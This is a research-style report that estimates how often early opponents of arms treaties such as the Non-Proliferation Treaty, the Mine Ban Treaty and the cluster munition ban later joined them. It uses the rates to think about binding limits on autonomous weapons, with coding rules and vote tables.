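# How often early opponents of arms treaties later join them, and what that implies for binding limits on AI

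## How arms treaties bind states and what a base rate is

An arms treaty is a written agreement in which states accept legal limits on using, making, storing, or selling a weapon. Governments have signed such agreements since the nineteenth century, on subjects from exploding bullets to nuclear tests. Powerful states have often opposed them at first. Some joined years later, and others still have not.

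The same thing may now be happening with artificial intelligence. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States and Russia blocked talks on a binding treaty about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. To estimate how often states that resist in this way later join, we need some treaty law, because "joining" has a precise meaning, and a little statistics, because the past cases are few and many of them are unfinished.

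### From proposal to withdrawal

Work on most arms treaties begins long before anyone negotiates. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) studied ten treaties and interviewed 21 diplomats, negotiators and other experts. Bennett concluded that work on definitions and verification often goes on for years or decades while supporters wait for a political opening, such as a horrific use of the weapon or the threat of one. Bennett chose the ten treaties partly because they were widely ratified, so the study is more informative about how treaties succeed than about how proposals fail.

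A proposal becomes a negotiation when a body of states gives it a mandate, which is a decision that talks will take place on a stated subject and usually by a stated date. Opponents can stop a treaty at this stage with little political damage, because no text exists yet and they never have to refuse publicly to sign one.

Once talks open, small groups do most of the negotiating. The chair often decides who sits in them and puts together the compromise text. Negotiators then adopt the text, which settles its wording. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty about how states make treaties, sets the default rules for adoption. All the states that took part in the drafting must consent, except that an international conference can adopt a text by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Adoption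 does not bind any state to the treaty, and a state can stay out or join, even ten years later, regardless of how it voted.

States then sign the treaty. Under most treaties among many states, signing shows only that a state intends to take steps towards joining, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012). Until it joins, its one duty is to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That duty ends if the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

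A state must consent to be bound by a treaty. A state that has signed does this by ratifying (some governments prefer the terms "acceptance" or "approval", which have the same legal effect). A state that never signed can usually accede, which has the same legal effect in one step. News reports tend to blur the difference between approval at home, such as a vote in parliament, and the deposit of a signed document with the treaty's depositary, the government or office that keeps its records. Only the deposit binds the state towards other states. There is generally no deadline for it, so a government can leave a signature unratified for decades.

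A treaty also has to enter into force, and its text sets the conditions. The ban on landmines needed 40 ratifications. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by all 44 named states, so any one of them can keep it from taking full legal effect for anyone by not ratifying. When a state joins a treaty already in force, its obligations start on the day it consents or after a waiting period set in the text.

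Most arms treaties also have a clause that lets states leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and the landmine ban requires six, though a state at war when the notice runs out stays bound by the ban until the fighting ends. If a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only where the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and then on at least twelve months' notice. A list of current members is therefore not enough for counting cases, because it leaves out states that joined and later left.

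### Why a treaty cannot bind a state that stays out

Unlike a parliamentary majority, which can bind the people who voted against it, a majority of states cannot impose a treaty on the rest. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state without its consent, and Article 35 requires that state to accept any obligation expressly and in writing. If two-thirds of the states at a conference adopt a text, the remaining third owe nothing under it unless they consent. The majority also cannot lawfully force them to join, because a treaty obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force is void.

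Article 38 preserves one exception, which is that a treaty rule can come to bind outsiders as customary international law, meaning rules that grow out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. Petrova (2025), in *Humanitarian Arms Control I*, a teaching unit for an EU course, describes how weapons rules from the early twentieth century came over time to bind some great powers that had not ratified them.

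This may not help much with early opponents. Many international lawyers hold that a state is not bound by a custom if it objected persistently while the custom was forming. Early opponents are the states most likely to have their objections on record. Customs also take a long time to form.

States that have not joined a treaty can change their behaviour without any legal duty to do so. The campaigners behind the landmine and cluster munition bans wanted to stigmatise the weapons to put pressure on states that had not signed. If that works, a state may stop using or exporting a weapon and still refuse the treaty. A count of the states that join does not include such changes, which is one reason a low count does not prove that a treaty had no effect.

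### Consensus forums and stand-alone treaties

The forum where states negotiate a treaty has a large effect on which states stay outside it. Some forums use a consensus rule, which lets any one participant block a decision. The main example for conventional weapons is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes it as a framework convention with five protocols, each on a specific weapon. A state that joins must accept at least two of the protocols and can decline the others, so CCW membership is weak evidence that a state accepted any particular ban. Because any one of the convention's 128 parties can block an agreement, a deal there is likely to rest on a low common denominator, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) put it.

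The alternative is for willing states to write a stand-alone treaty without the others. Small and medium-sized states did this with campaigners on landmines and then on cluster munitions, while the United States, Russia and China opposed both texts. Both bans are total, covering production, stockpiling, transfer and use, but neither treaty includes inspections. According to Petrova, the states report on themselves each year, and campaign groups publish their own monitoring reports.

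A majority in the UN General Assembly can also convene talks, as it did for the 2017 nuclear weapons ban. Bennett finds that states increasingly turn to the Assembly to get around the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva negotiating body that also works by consensus and has been deadlocked for years.

The choice of forum skews any later count of opponents who join a treaty. In a consensus forum, determined opponents tend to block a treaty or weaken it until they can accept it, so any treaty that emerges has few declared opponents at first, and those few may have little left to object to. The opponents of a stand-alone treaty start outside it and often include the states that own most of the weapons. Comparing how many opponents later joined each type of treaty, without allowing for this difference, would overstate how well consensus forums persuade opponents.

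### The treaties in the record

The cases come from eight treaties. Membership changes slightly in most years, so several counts here are rounded. The UN's online treaty database has exact figures for all eight except the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1963 test ban, which are not deposited with the Secretary-General.

- **Mine Ban Treaty** (adopted 1997, in force 1999): bans anti-personnel landmines. About 160 parties.
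- **Convention on Cluster Munitions** (2008, in force 2010): bans weapons that scatter many small bomblets over a wide area. About 110 parties.
- **CCW Protocol IV** (1995, in force 1998): bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. About 110 parties, fewer than the CCW itself.
- **Chemical Weapons Convention** (1992, in force 1997): bans chemical weapons, with inspections and supervised destruction of stocks. 193 parties.
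- **Non-Proliferation Treaty** (1968, in force 1970): lets five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being and bars all other members from getting them. All but four states take part, by the count in the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025).
- **Partial Test Ban Treaty** (1963, in force the same year): bans nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. About 125 parties.
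- **Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty** (1996, not in force): bans all nuclear test explosions. Nearly 180 ratifications.
- **Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons** (2017, in force 2021): bans nuclear weapons outright. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) counts 101 countries that have joined or are in the process of joining. All nine nuclear-armed states are outside.

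The figure of 101 includes both states that the treaty already binds and states that have only started the process of joining, so the legal terms matter.

### Base rate, reference class and censoring

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. Forecasters start from the base rate and then adjust for whatever is unusual about the current case. Most of the disagreement between careful forecasters tends to be about which cases belong in the reference class.

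In an invented example, a treaty opened in 2000 over the objections of ten states. Four of them had joined by the end of 2020, after 3, 5, 8 and 12 years. The base rate for joining within twenty years is therefore 40%.

Suppose three of the ten states were major powers and none of those three joined. Someone forecasting what a major power will do next could start from 40%, using all ten states, or from zero, using only the three. The smaller group is more similar to the state being forecast, but it provides very little information. If each major power really had a 40% chance of joining, all three would still stay out about one time in five (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22). Zero out of three is a reason to forecast below 40%, but it is far from enough to conclude that a major power will never join. With so few cases, it seems better to work out the answer using both groups and see how much the results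 differ than to pick one.

The choice of reference class also determines what a base rate measures. All ten states in the example faced a finished treaty, so the 40% measures how often opponents join once a treaty exists. It doesn't measure the chance that anyone will write one, which has to happen first for AI.

The six states still outside in 2020 raise a different problem, because one of them might join later, say in 2023. Statisticians call this censoring. The record ends before we know whether these states will ever join, so "has not joined" can't be read as "will never join". Censoring distorts the results most when old and new treaties are pooled. Suppose a second invented treaty opened in 2015 against five opponents, none of whom had joined by 2020. Pooling the two treaties lowers the share of opponents that joined from four in ten to four in fifteen, or 27%. This drop doesn't show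 that states have become more reluctant to join, because the second treaty had been open for only five years, and only two of the first treaty's ten opponents had joined by that age.

One remedy is to count the years that states spend outside a treaty as well as the number of states. The four states that joined the first treaty spent a combined 28 years outside it (3 + 5 + 8 + 12), and the six holdouts spent 120. The five opponents of the second treaty add 25, making 173. Four joinings in 173 years is a joining rate of about 2.3% a year, compared with 2.7% (four in 148) for the first treaty alone. Adding the newer treaty cut the simple share by a third but the joining rate by only about a seventh, because the rate counts each newer opponent only for its five years outside. The rate assumes that an opponent is equally likely to join in any year, which may well be wrong if most opponents who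 ever join do so early.

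## Deciding who counts as an early opponent and what counts as joining

In the worked example, we already knew which ten states had opposed the treaty and when four of them joined. For a real treaty, a forecaster has to decide both, and careful people can disagree. The UN General Assembly's vote on the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a good case to practise on because an official list shows how each member voted, and the states have had nearly sixty years to change their position.

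### How to measure opposition

On 12 June 1968, about three weeks before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution commending it. The roll call in the resolution, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), lists 95 states in favour, 4 against, 21 abstaining and 4 not voting. The International Atomic Energy Agency's bulletin that year listed the same 25 states as voting against or abstaining. A US government fact sheet hosted by the Federation of American Scientists gives joining dates for all of them except Cuba, which acceded in November 2002 according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency.

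| Joined | Voted no | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | | Mali (1970), Central African Republic (1970), Burundi (1971), Gabon (1974), Rwanda (1975), Sierra Leone (1975), Portugal (1977), Congo-Brazzaville (1978) |
| 1980s | | Uganda (1982), Guinea (1985), Malawi (1986), Spain (1987), Saudi Arabia (1988) |
| 1990s | Albania (1990), Tanzania (1991), Zambia (1991) | France (1992), Burma (1992), Niger (1992), Mauritania (1993), Algeria (1995), Argentina (1995), Brazil (1998) |
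| 2000s | Cuba (2002) | |
| Still outside | | India |

So 24 of the 25 (96%) joined, as did 93 of the 95 states that voted in favour (98%). The 93 include the government in Taiwan, which then held China's seat and ratified in 1970. Israel and Pakistan voted in favour but never joined. The vote was therefore almost useless for predicting whether a state would eventually join. It was a better guide to timing, since only Mali of the 25 had joined by the time the treaty entered into force in March 1970.

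A "no" vote is the clearest sign of opposition, but it is rare because a government that dislikes a popular treaty can abstain instead. Counting only "no" votes in 1968 leaves four cases and omits France and India. Some "yes" votes were probably reluctant. The Wilson Center's *The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968), a French foreign ministry note with a summary by the archive, describes delegations going along with the resolution under intense Soviet and American pressure. France had abstained, so its diplomats had some reason to doubt the majority's sincerity.

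Adding abstentions gives 25 cases but groups together states that joined at very different speeds. Mali signed a year after abstaining and ratified before the treaty was in force, while France did not join for 24 years.

Which states count as early opponents also depends on the resolution chosen. The UN General Assembly's *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1967) records that a related resolution passed in December 1967 by 110 votes to none, with 8 abstentions. Argentina, Brazil and Algeria voted for that resolution but abstained on the finished text six months later. Afghanistan and Cyprus abstained first and then voted in favour, and both had joined the treaty by early 1970. The vote on the finished text is the one to use, because that is the text a state later has to accept or refuse.

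Consensus forums may hold no vote, which leaves obstruction as the main evidence of opposition, as in the autonomous weapons talks that the United States and Russia blocked in November 2026. Obstruction is hard to code fairly, because every serious negotiator tries to change the text. According to the French note, Italy and Mexico forced changes on the superpowers in 1968. Both then voted in favour, and Mexico ratified the following January. If pressing for amendments counted as obstruction, Mexico would be an opponent that joined in seven months. It seems better to count only acts that would stop a treaty: boycotting the talks, refusing a mandate, or withholding consensus on the final text.

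The last possible test is whether a state had failed to sign, which also covers governments without a UN vote. Using opening day as the deadline is too strict, since it would count Canada, which signed on 23 July 1968, and Sweden, which signed that August, as opponents. Entry into force is a more sensible deadline, because after that a state could only accede. By then 31 UN members had not signed, not counting Ukraine and Belarus, which had their own UN seats but were part of the Soviet Union.

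| Measure of opposition | Opponents | Joined | Still outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted no | 4 | 4 (100%) | None |
| Voted no or abstained | 25 | 24 (96%) | India |
| UN members that had not signed by 5 March 1970 | 31 | 28 (90%) | India, Israel, Pakistan |

The definitions give similar percentages, but they differ much more in how they classify the states that matter most to a forecast about major powers. Seven governments that had not signed by March 1970 either had nuclear weapons already or later built them: France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. Only France and India count as opponents in the vote. Israel, Pakistan and South Africa voted in favour, and the governments in Beijing and Pyongyang had no seat.

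No single measure is good enough, so a state should count as an early opponent if it voted against or abstained on the finished text, boycotted or obstructed the talks, or publicly refused to sign when the treaty opened. A missing signature is not enough without a public refusal. Thailand, for example, voted in favour, did not sign and acceded in 1972, which looks more like administrative delay than opposition. The coder should record which kinds of evidence apply to each state, so that someone who distrusts abstentions can remove them and recalculate.

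### Objecting to the idea or to the text

A state that rejects any limit on a weapon and later accepts one has changed its position. If a state holds out for a weaker text, gets it and joins, the change is mostly in the treaty. Counting both as opponents who changed their minds makes persuasion look easier than it is. For AI, the chance that the United States accepts strong limits is different from the chance that negotiators write limits weak enough for it to accept.

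It isn't always obvious whether a state opposes a treaty's purpose or only its terms. In May 1968 Finland, speaking for the resolution's sponsors, told the Assembly's First Committee that nearly five weeks of debate had confirmed almost unanimous support for the treaty's main purpose, according to United Nations records. Sponsors have reason to play down dissent, but if Finland was roughly right, most of the resistance was to the terms.

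Not all of those objections called for a weaker treaty. According to the Wilson Center account, the most important resistance came from Black African states that wanted American concessions over South Africa's rule of South West Africa, now Namibia. India refused to join, arguing that the treaty divided the world into nuclear "haves" and "have-nots", according to a 2018 article from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Weakening the text would not have removed that division. The coding therefore needs four categories of objection: to the idea itself, to a text the state found too strong, to a text it found too weak or unequal, and to something outside the treaty.

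One check is whether a state joined the same text it had opposed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has not been amended since 1968, so the 24 states joined the wording they had declined to endorse, although some may have received something outside the text in return.

A count based on the vote also leaves out the early opponents who were easiest to win over, and this problem is harder to fix. Some delegations dropped their resistance when the superpowers revised the draft before the vote, and then voted in favour. The French note described these concessions as "more apparent than real" but as giving delegations a pretext to agree.

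### What counts as joining

A state joins a treaty when it consents to be bound, and signature should be recorded in a separate column. Elsig and Milewicz's *The Politics of Treaty Signature* gives evidence that signature and ratification have different causes. They studied 52 treaties from 1990 to 2005, on many subjects besides weapons, and expected states with larger delegations at the talks to be more likely to sign. They found that participation promoted signature but did not lead to prompt ratification. They argue that diplomats who have worked on a text become attached to it and press their governments to sign, while ratification depends on domestic politics, where diplomats have little influence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the number of signatories to a convention against financing terrorism rose from 42 to 131 in three months, but many of the signatories were slow to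 ratify.

Whether joining means signing or ratifying can change how a major power is classified. The United States signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, but has never ratified it. Treating signature as joining would count the United States as a member for thirty years. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CTBT and PTBT Membership* (2015) counted 183 signatures and 164 ratifications. Signature is still worth recording because, as Elsig and Milewicz argue, it puts pressure on the domestic bodies that decide on ratification.

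Some states accept part of a treaty, or change what they do, without joining. United Nations records show that in December 1968 Argentina told the General Assembly it had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty but agreed that the IAEA should run the treaty's inspections. It did not join until 1995. Changes like this may matter more in practice than a late ratification by a state with no weapons, but they are hard to count because coders would disagree about how much change is enough, and a government can usually reverse a policy without giving notice. Such changes do not count as joining and belong in a notes column, with a date and the government's own statement.

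### What joining cost

A 96% rate would be encouraging for anyone who hopes that today's opponents of AI limits will accept them later. It becomes much less so if one asks what the 24 states gave up. Three levels of cost seem to be enough:

- **A weapon in service:** the state's forces hold the weapon, and the treaty requires the state to destroy it or stop using it.
- **A future option:** the state does not have the weapon but has a programme, facilities closed to inspectors, or an official policy of keeping the right to build it.
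- **Nothing:** the state has neither, or the treaty lets it keep what it has.

None of the 24 gave up a nuclear weapon in service. France was allowed to keep its arsenal because Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and France had done so. Argentina and Brazil had both worked on enriching uranium outside international inspection, so they gave up the option of building a weapon later. States such as Burundi and Mali had no programme to give up.

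India is the only one of the 25 still outside the treaty, and the only one that would now have to give up weapons in service to join. It first exploded a nuclear device in 1974, after the cut-off date, so it would have to enter as a state without nuclear weapons and disarm. In 1968 it would have given up only the option of building them. Because what a state must give up can increase while it waits, the entry should record what that was on the day of joining or, for a holdout, on the last day of the count. One state is too little to prove that this decides whether states join, but the 96% is in effect a rate for states that did not have to disarm.

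Old weapons are a borderline case, because an army may have planned to scrap them anyway. They should count as weapons in service, with a note. Otherwise the coder has to guess at secret military plans, and may be tempted to judge a weapon worthless because the state later gave it up.

### Dates, withdrawals and changes of government

Each opponent's time to joining is counted from the day the treaty opens for signature, since no state can join earlier. A state that did not exist then is not an early opponent. South Sudan, for example, is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but became independent only in 2011. If a treaty has several depositaries, they can record different dates for the same state. The FAS fact sheet uses the earliest date, which is a reasonable rule for every treaty.

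The end date has a larger effect. Of the 25 states, 8 had joined by the end of 1980 (32%) and 13 by the end of 1989 (52%), so a forecaster at the end of the Cold War would have concluded that opponents join about half the time. This report uses 30 November 2026, fixed in advance so that nobody can choose a convenient date. Membership may well change soon afterwards, since Iranian MPs were debating a possible exit from the NPT that month (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). An Iranian exit would not change the figures for early opponents, though, because Iran voted for the treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1970.

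An early opponent that joins and then withdraws should count as having joined, with the withdrawal date in its own column. This gives both the share that ever joined and the share still in the treaty on the end date. The two shares are the same for the 25 states but may differ for the landmine ban, which five states have left. Some withdrawals are disputed. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and announced its exit in 2003, but the parties disagree about whether it left lawfully. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* gives 191 parties, including North Korea, while the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years* lists it among the five states outside the treaty. In such cases the coder should use the date the state says it left and note the dispute.

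When a state breaks up, the successor that continues its legal identity keeps its record, as Russia does for the Soviet Union. The other new states start with no record of opposition. A state also keeps its record when its government changes, but the change needs a note because it may help explain why the state joined. Portugal and Spain, for example, were dictatorships when they abstained and democracies when they acceded.

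China needs a special rule because the government in Taiwan cast its vote in favour in 1968, but Beijing took over the UN seat in 1971 and acceded to the treaty in 1992. It is sensible to code the position of the government that controls the weapons. The 1968 vote then doesn't count as China's, and whether China was an early opponent depends on what Beijing said about the treaty at the time.

### The coding table

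Each early opponent of each treaty gets its own line, so France may appear several times. The first row lists the permitted entries.

| Treaty | State | Evidence of opposition | Objection | Signed | Joined | Cost | Left | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Permitted entries* | *Name* | *No vote, abstention, obstruction, public refusal* | *Idea, too strong, too weak or unequal, outside issue* | *Date or never* | *Date or holdout* | *Weapon, option, nothing* | *Date or blank* | *Changed behaviour, new government, disputes* |
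| Mine Ban Treaty | | | | | | | | |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | | | | | | | | |
| CCW Protocol IV | | | | | | | | |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | | | | | | | | |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | | | | | | | | |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | | | | | | | | |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | | | | | | | | |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | | | | | | | | |

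## The record on landmines and cluster munitions

Early opponents of the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions joined much less often than early opponents of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These two treaties are a harder test because the main states that resisted them already had the weapons and would have had to destroy them. Of the sixteen clearest early opponents of the landmine ban, three joined, and one of those has since left. Of the eleven clearest opponents of the cluster munition ban, only Japan joined.

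### How willing states wrote the landmine ban

The landmine ban grew out of a disappointing round of talks in the CCW. At a review conference that ran from September 1995 to May 1996, governments tried to tighten the convention's protocol on mines. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), the states that used mines most refused to accept strong limits, and the consensus rule let them block the other states from adopting them. The amended protocol banned anti-personnel mines that ordinary detectors cannot find and allowed long-lived mines only inside marked and guarded minefields. States could delay complying with some of these rules for nine years.

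The weak amended protocol attracted the states that later refused the ban. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States all accepted it between 1998 and 2005.

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a conference in Ottawa for 50 states and 24 observers that wanted to go further. He closed it by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Small and middle powers and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines ran the talks that followed, known as the Ottawa process, and kept them out of UN bodies that decide by consensus. Austria wrote the first draft. To take full part in the final talks, in Oslo in September 1997, governments first had to endorse the aim of a total ban. The Oslo conference could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote, so no state had a veto.

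On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty. It took effect in March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty, according to the Canadian parliamentary library, which Global Rift cites. The ban applies "under any circumstances", and members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten. The treaty allows no reservations, so a state cannot exempt itself from part of it when joining.

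### The Korean exception and American policy since

The United States was the first country to propose a UN resolution for a landmine ban, in November 1996, but it wanted to negotiate the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, where Russia and China also sat. Its members could not agree to start negotiations. American negotiators joined the Ottawa process only in August 1997, a few weeks before the final talks.

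The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, where American and South Korean planners relied on mines to slow a North Korean invasion. It also wanted to keep anti-tank mines that come packed with small anti-personnel mines to stop soldiers from clearing them, and to be able to leave the treaty in wartime. The other delegations refused a permanent exception for Korea, which could have led other states with dangerous borders to demand their own. Late in the talks, the Americans offered to accept a nine-year delay instead, but that failed too, and on 17 September 1997 President Clinton announced that the United States would not sign. Clinton had called for the elimination of anti-personnel mines three years earlier, so the American objections were to the strictness of the text rather than its aim.

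The United States has changed its policy repeatedly since then. In 1998 the Clinton administration said it would sign by 2006 if it could find substitutes. The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Convention* describes the later changes. In February 2004 the Bush administration announced that the United States would not join. In 2014 the Obama administration said it meant to join eventually, stopped producing and buying the mines, and reserved their use for Korea. The Trump administration allowed production and worldwide deployment in 2020, and the Biden administration returned to the 2014 approach in 2022.

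In late 2024 the Biden administration announced transfers of banned mines to Ukraine as a limited exception. On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the 2022 policy. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026), his memo removes the geographic limits and lets combatant commanders decide where to use "non-persistent" mines, which the treaty bans even though they are designed to stop working after a set time.

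Democratic administrations in the United States moved towards the Mine Ban Treaty and Republican ones moved away. In 1998 and 2014, administrations said they intended to join, either conditionally or eventually, but neither statement led to a signature. A forecaster should give such statements little weight unless the government also asks the Senate to act.

US practice on landmines changed much less than its stated policy. Abramson notes that the United States had refrained from exporting banned mines until the transfers to Ukraine. It produced no new ones and used them only once after the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002. The Arms Control Association knows of no new use or production during Trump's first term, although US policy then allowed both.

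### The ten abstainers and the opponents the vote missed

On 10 December 1996 the General Assembly urged states to pursue a ban on anti-personnel mines, by 155 votes to none. Ten states abstained: Belarus, China, Cuba, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea, Syria and Turkey (United Nations 1996, press release). The same ten had abstained in committee a month earlier. Israel told the committee that it faced a continuing threat of hostilities and terrorist activity along its border, and could not accept a complete ban until it had effective alternatives (United Nations 1996, meeting record). It supported a gradual process in the meantime.

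Of the states that abstained in the 1996 UN vote on a landmine ban, only Belarus and Turkey have joined the Mine Ban Treaty, both in September 2003. But the vote misses some of the most important opponents because it was on the idea of a ban, before any treaty text existed. The United States, India, Egypt, Iran, Myanmar and Finland all voted in favour in committee, but none of them signed the treaty.

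The Assembly's first vote on the finished treaty, in December 1997, is a better test. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the UNGA Mine Ban Treaty Resolution* lists eleven states outside the treaty that abstained that year and every year afterwards until about 2014. Five of them (Egypt, India, Iran, Myanmar and the United States) are not among the ten from 1996. Finland also counts as an early opponent because it publicly declined to sign on defence grounds.

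None of the sixteen states signed, and all of them had mines in stock, so two columns of the coding table would have the same entry for every state.

| State | Evidence of opposition | Objection | Joined | Left | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | Abstention 1996 | Outside issue | 3 Sept 2003 | | Wanted help destroying Soviet stocks |
| Turkey | Abstention 1996 | Too strong | 25 Sept 2003 | | Joined on the same day as Greece |
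| Finland | Public refusal | Too strong | 9 Jan 2012 | 10 Jan 2026 | Cited Russia when leaving |
| China | Abstention 1996 | Too strong | Holdout | | Later voted for the annual UN resolution |
| Cuba | Abstention 1996, 1997 | Too strong | Holdout | | |
| Egypt | Abstention 1997 | Outside issue | Holdout | | Wants those who laid wartime mines to pay for clearance |
| India | Abstention 1997 | Too strong | Holdout | | Mined its border with Pakistan in 2001–02 |
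| Iran | Abstention 1997 | Too strong | Holdout | | Recent use |
| Israel | Abstention 1996, 1997 | Too strong | Holdout | | Stopped exports in 1994 |
| Myanmar | Abstention 1997 | Not established | Holdout | | Widespread recent use |
| North Korea | Abstention 1996 | Not established | Holdout | | Recent use |
| Pakistan | Abstention 1996, 1997 | Too strong | Holdout | | |
| Russia | Abstention 1996, 1997 | Too strong | Holdout | | Widespread use in Ukraine |
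| South Korea | Abstention 1996, 1997 | Too strong | Holdout | | |
| Syria | Abstention 1996, 1997 | Not established | Holdout | | New government since December 2024 |
| United States | Abstention 1997, public refusal | Too strong | Holdout | | Repeated policy changes |

The list is probably incomplete, because other states that abstained in 1997 later changed their votes. The Campaign names eight besides China that used to abstain or miss the vote: Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Laos, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia, Mongolia, Morocco and Tonga. Counting all eight as opponents overstates the number, since the Marshall Islands had signed the treaty in 1997, but it makes little difference to the share that joined. Two of the ten abstainers joined (20%), as did three of the sixteen (19%) and five of the twenty-four (21%).

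Lebanon fits none of these definitions, though it came to oppose the treaty more openly than most states. It voted for the annual resolutions at first, but in 1999 it cast the only vote against them that the Campaign's list records, and it then abstained for years. It became a party on 1 May 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Lebanese governments had shown interest in the treaty since the early 2000s but cited the country's security situation as an obstacle.

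### Why three opponents joined

Belarus had inherited about four million Soviet mines. Most were a small air-dropped type filled with a toxic liquid explosive, which made them dangerous and expensive to destroy. The government's main difficulty was the cost, and it sought foreign help to cover it. It missed its 2008 deadline and finished destroying the mines in 2017 with money from the European Union. Under the coding rule, Belarus counts as having given up a weapon in service, but it was probably glad to be rid of these mines.

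Turkey's case is more relevant to rivals. In 2001, as relations between Greece and Turkey were improving, their foreign ministers announced that the two countries would join the treaty together. Greece had signed in 1997 but had not ratified. Both governments deposited their documents at the UN on 25 September 2003, so neither had to give up its mines first. Turkey was also a candidate for EU membership, which gave it another reason to adopt the same policy as its neighbours. It later destroyed nearly three million mines.

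Finland's army relied on mines to defend the country's long border with Russia, and successive governments put off joining the Mine Ban Treaty while the army bought replacement weapons. By 2012 Finland and Poland were the last two EU members outside the treaty. Finland acceded that January, and Poland, which had signed in 1997, ratified in December. Each destroyed about a million mines.

Belarus and Turkey were already voting for the annual UN resolution before they joined, as were at least ten other states that joined later. A change of vote therefore seems a useful early sign, though less so because some states vote for the resolution and stay outside. Around 2014 the Campaign named fifteen states outside the treaty that regularly voted yes, some from the beginning and others after years of abstaining or staying away. By the end of November 2026, Sri Lanka, the Marshall Islands and Tonga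 had joined, but the other twelve, including China, had not. Still, none of the fourteen states that the Campaign listed as persistent abstainers joined.

### Reluctant producers that came in before the text closed

France, the United Kingdom and Japan all made or held landmines and had doubts about a total ban, but by December 1997 they were ready to sign. They don't count as early opponents, so the table leaves out two major powers that changed position during the talks.

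In France, where the aid group Handicap International led a strong campaign, the government had ended mine exports and then production, but in 1996 it still reserved the right to use mines when it judged them absolutely necessary to protect its troops. The Socialist-led government that took office in June 1997 dropped that condition. The British Conservative government wanted to keep self-destructing mines and preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament. Labour won the election of May 1997 and announced a ban within three weeks. Japan sympathised with the American position at Oslo, but Keizo Obuchi, who became foreign minister during the talks, argued that Japan could not fund mine clearance in Cambodia while refusing to join the treaty. All three countries were parties to the treaty by the end of September 1998.

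In two of the three cases the change followed an election, and in all three it came within a few months of the signing date. Axworthy's deadline may have helped by forcing governments to choose.

### The Oslo process and the cluster munition ban

The campaign against cluster munitions followed the same route. In November 2006 the members of the CCW failed to agree to negotiate on the weapon, and Norway invited willing governments to Oslo. *Banning Cluster Munitions* (Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action, 2009) describes the talks, known as the Oslo process, as using the diplomatic model of the landmine ban.

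In February 2007, 46 of the 49 governments at the first meeting endorsed the Oslo declaration, a promise to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Japan, Poland and Romania refused. The declaration covered cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians" but did not settle which types those were, so governments that hoped to keep some of their weapons could endorse it.

The United Kingdom was one of the most important advocates of wider exemptions from the treaty banning cluster munitions. It wanted to keep an artillery shell that carried M85 bomblets, which have a backup fuse that should destroy them if they fail to explode on impact. Makers put the failure rate at about 1%, but in southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired M85 bomblets in 2006, clearance experts found that closer to 10% had failed. Several retired British generals also called publicly for a ban. On 28 May 2008,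 two days before negotiators in Dublin adopted the treaty, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions. Without Britain, the other governments seeking wider exemptions had much less chance of getting them.

The final text still made concessions to American allies and to states with advanced weapons:

- Article 2 exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions, if each one is heavy, finds and attacks a single target, and can destroy and disable itself electronically. This protected shells that Germany and France wanted to keep.
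- Article 21 lets members take part in joint operations with outside states that might use cluster munitions. This mattered to NATO members and to Japan.
- Members have eight years to destroy their stocks, and can ask for longer.

Japan signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions on the opening day, 3 December 2008, and became a party the following July. The exemptions seem to have helped, because Japan's defence depends on American forces that use the weapon. Poland and Romania could have joined on the same terms but stayed out. So did Finland, which took part in the Dublin talks and then announced that it would not sign.

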